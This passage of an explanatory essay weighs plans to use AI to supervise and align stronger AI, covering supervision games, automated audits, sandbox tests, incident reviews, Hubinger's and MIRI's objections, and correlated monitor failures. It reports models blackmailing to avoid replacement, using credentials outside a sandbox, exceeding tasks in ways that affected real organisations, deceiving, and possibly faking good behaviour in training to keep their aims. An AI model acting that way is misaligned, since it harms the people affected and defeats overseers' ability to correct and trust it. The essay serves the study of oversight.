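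The percentages already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages, all of which must succeed. If each of ten stages has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra stages help when Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, and that a single step is best when the game strongly favours the Houdini.

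They also point out that a small risk adds up if people have to take it repeatedly. If a company hands over to a stronger generation of AI once a month and each handover has a 1% chance of permanent failure, its chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 months.

We cannot predict from these numbers how a real superintelligence would behave. The models were playing roles in simple games and deceived because they were told to. The debaters also really opposed each other, whereas more advanced AIs might cooperate against the judge. The results do suggest that giving everyone faster computers would help the supervisor in some tasks and the attacker in others. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so making both stronger by the same amount would favour the Guard, but in Backdoor Code it would favour the Houdini. Since supervision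 generally worked better when the gap in ability was smaller, developers also have a reason to make each new generation only a little stronger than its supervisor.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Leike's best evidence of progress comes from automated audits. An auditing AI receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. Another AI then scores the conversation. By this measure, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Some earlier models had readily blackmailed people in such tests to avoid being replaced. After some fairly simple additions to the training data, such behaviour almost disappeared.

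The audits measure how often one AI, using invented situations, can provoke behaviour that another AI recognises as bad. Leike calls them very imperfect but the best measure available. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to be safe or only to do well on alignment benchmarks. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control.

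A second measure, of whether a model stays within its bounds when it could leave them, improved sharply in 2026. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 could be higher in real work, since it more often suspects that it is in a test. Even 3.1% is a lot for an agent that works all day. If the agent had a hundred such opportunities, each with an independent 3.1% risk, it would have a 96% chance of taking at least one.

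The older model also failed outside artificial tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used AI to look for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. People would have needed roughly 800 working years to read the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each.

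Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is a striking example of computing power being used for supervision, but four cases are a small test. A reviewer who misses half of all incidents has a one in sixteen chance of catching all four.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. It reportedly deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. This shows that alignment does not improve automatically from one model to the next. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing and acted on it, and in November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

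In October METR published an outside opinion on Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

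The review assesses the strength of a safety argument using only Anthropic's own report, with no new tests of models. Its reasoning still counts against Leike's plan. If safety rests on the models' limited ability, it will weaken as they become good enough to do the research. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated a similar risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

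In December Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced that over the past year it had shifted away from its long-term goal of explaining them completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so supervisors learn less from reading their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

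This decision is evidence of how well researchers understand the models, not direct evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic already monitors its systems with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. With a partial view of that activity, researchers could still catch an AI planning something forbidden, but they could not rule out having missed something.

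### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, thinks current models are pretty well aligned and calls Leike's plan a very good one. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he worries that researchers have faced only the easy versions of the problem. When a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, the team can fix it and try again. Once models do things too complex for people to follow, people have no reliable way to check their work.

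Hubinger is most concerned about training AIs to pursue goals in the real world over months or years, as the head of a company does. Such training rewards an AI for gaining money and influence. It may also give the AI lasting aims of its own. The AI would then have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those aims, and good results in training would no longer push its aims towards what people want. Early in 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. In late 2025, he wrote that companies had not yet done enough of this training to test the prediction.

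He thinks people can't skip these problems by building an automated researcher. It will take over their work gradually, so they may still be doing much of it when the hard part begins. They must also align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. If they haven't worked on those problems, they won't know what to ask of it or how to judge its answers. And if companies are racing each other, it may not have time to finish.

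The only objection that threatens the logic of Leike's argument is that the AI doing the research must be aligned first, which could make the plan circular. Leike replies that a human-level model is much easier to align than a superintelligence, since people can read its work. But reading the work only shows whether it is good, and Hubinger worries about an AI that does good work for the wrong reasons.

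He therefore wants people to practise on models that they have deliberately made misaligned, as OpenAI's 2023 plan also proposed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that researchers call these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species used in biology. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether an AI auditor detects it. This works only for kinds of misalignment that people have thought of and can produce.

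### MIRI's position

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more pessimistic. Its *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI thinks the obstacle is that nobody yet understands how to align a superintelligence, not that computing power is short, and it does not claim that alignment is impossible. On this view, faster computers make things worse because they bring superintelligence closer without improving anyone's understanding of how to align it.

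MIRI also gives a reason to doubt that people would have much time to use a human-level AI researcher. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professional Go player to never losing to the best. If AI improved as quickly at alignment research, people could check its work for only a short time before it surpassed them.

Progress in research has been more uneven than in Go. MIRI itself expects AI to combine abilities far below and far above the human level, and METR's results for Mythos 5 fit this. This unevenness gives people more time but raises another difficulty for Leike, because there may never be an AI that is at human level in every ability. An automated researcher could write mathematics that nobody can follow while still making poor choices about what to study. People could then check its judgment, but they would need another AI to check its proofs.

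Leike could answer MIRI that researchers produce understanding, so AIs that do research might produce it too. The remaining disagreement would be about whether people would recognise the right theory of alignment if an AI gave it to them. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify a proof. The available tests for alignment measure behaviour that people can already judge, but the theory would have to be right about an AI whose behaviour they can't judge.

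### Many copies of one mistake

Using AI to supervise AI also requires that the supervisor not side with the AI it supervises. Barak considers it perhaps the best news in AI safety that models have shown little scheming or collusion, which is why companies can use models to monitor other models. He warns that if this changed, it would be hard even to measure how well aligned the models were.

Models can also fail together without any bad intention. Suppose a checker misses one flaw in ten. If ten checkers make their mistakes independently, all ten will miss only one flaw in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, ten will miss as many flaws as one. If the copies share a blind spot that covers 1% of flaws but are otherwise independent, they will always miss at least 1% of flaws, however many copies are used.

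In a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, a reader argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this protection would be lost if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research. The reader adds that a shared error could enter almost anywhere, because fuzzy judgment is not limited to a few separate tasks that people could check by hand. For example, an AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd result to mention.

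Debate does not remove the problem, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater, Bob, can win by expressing doubt about an argument even when he cannot find the flaw in it. But if both copies are confident that a false statement is true, Bob will not doubt it.

More computing power lets a company run more copies of a model, but it does not by itself make the copies' mistakes independent. The company can get some independence by using models from other developers, though these learn from much of the same human writing. It can also have people check a random sample of the work, and use proof checkers wherever the question is precise enough. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. This review may well catch mistakes that people missed, but Anthropic needs other reviewers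 to catch problems in any blind spot that Claude shares with the models being assessed.
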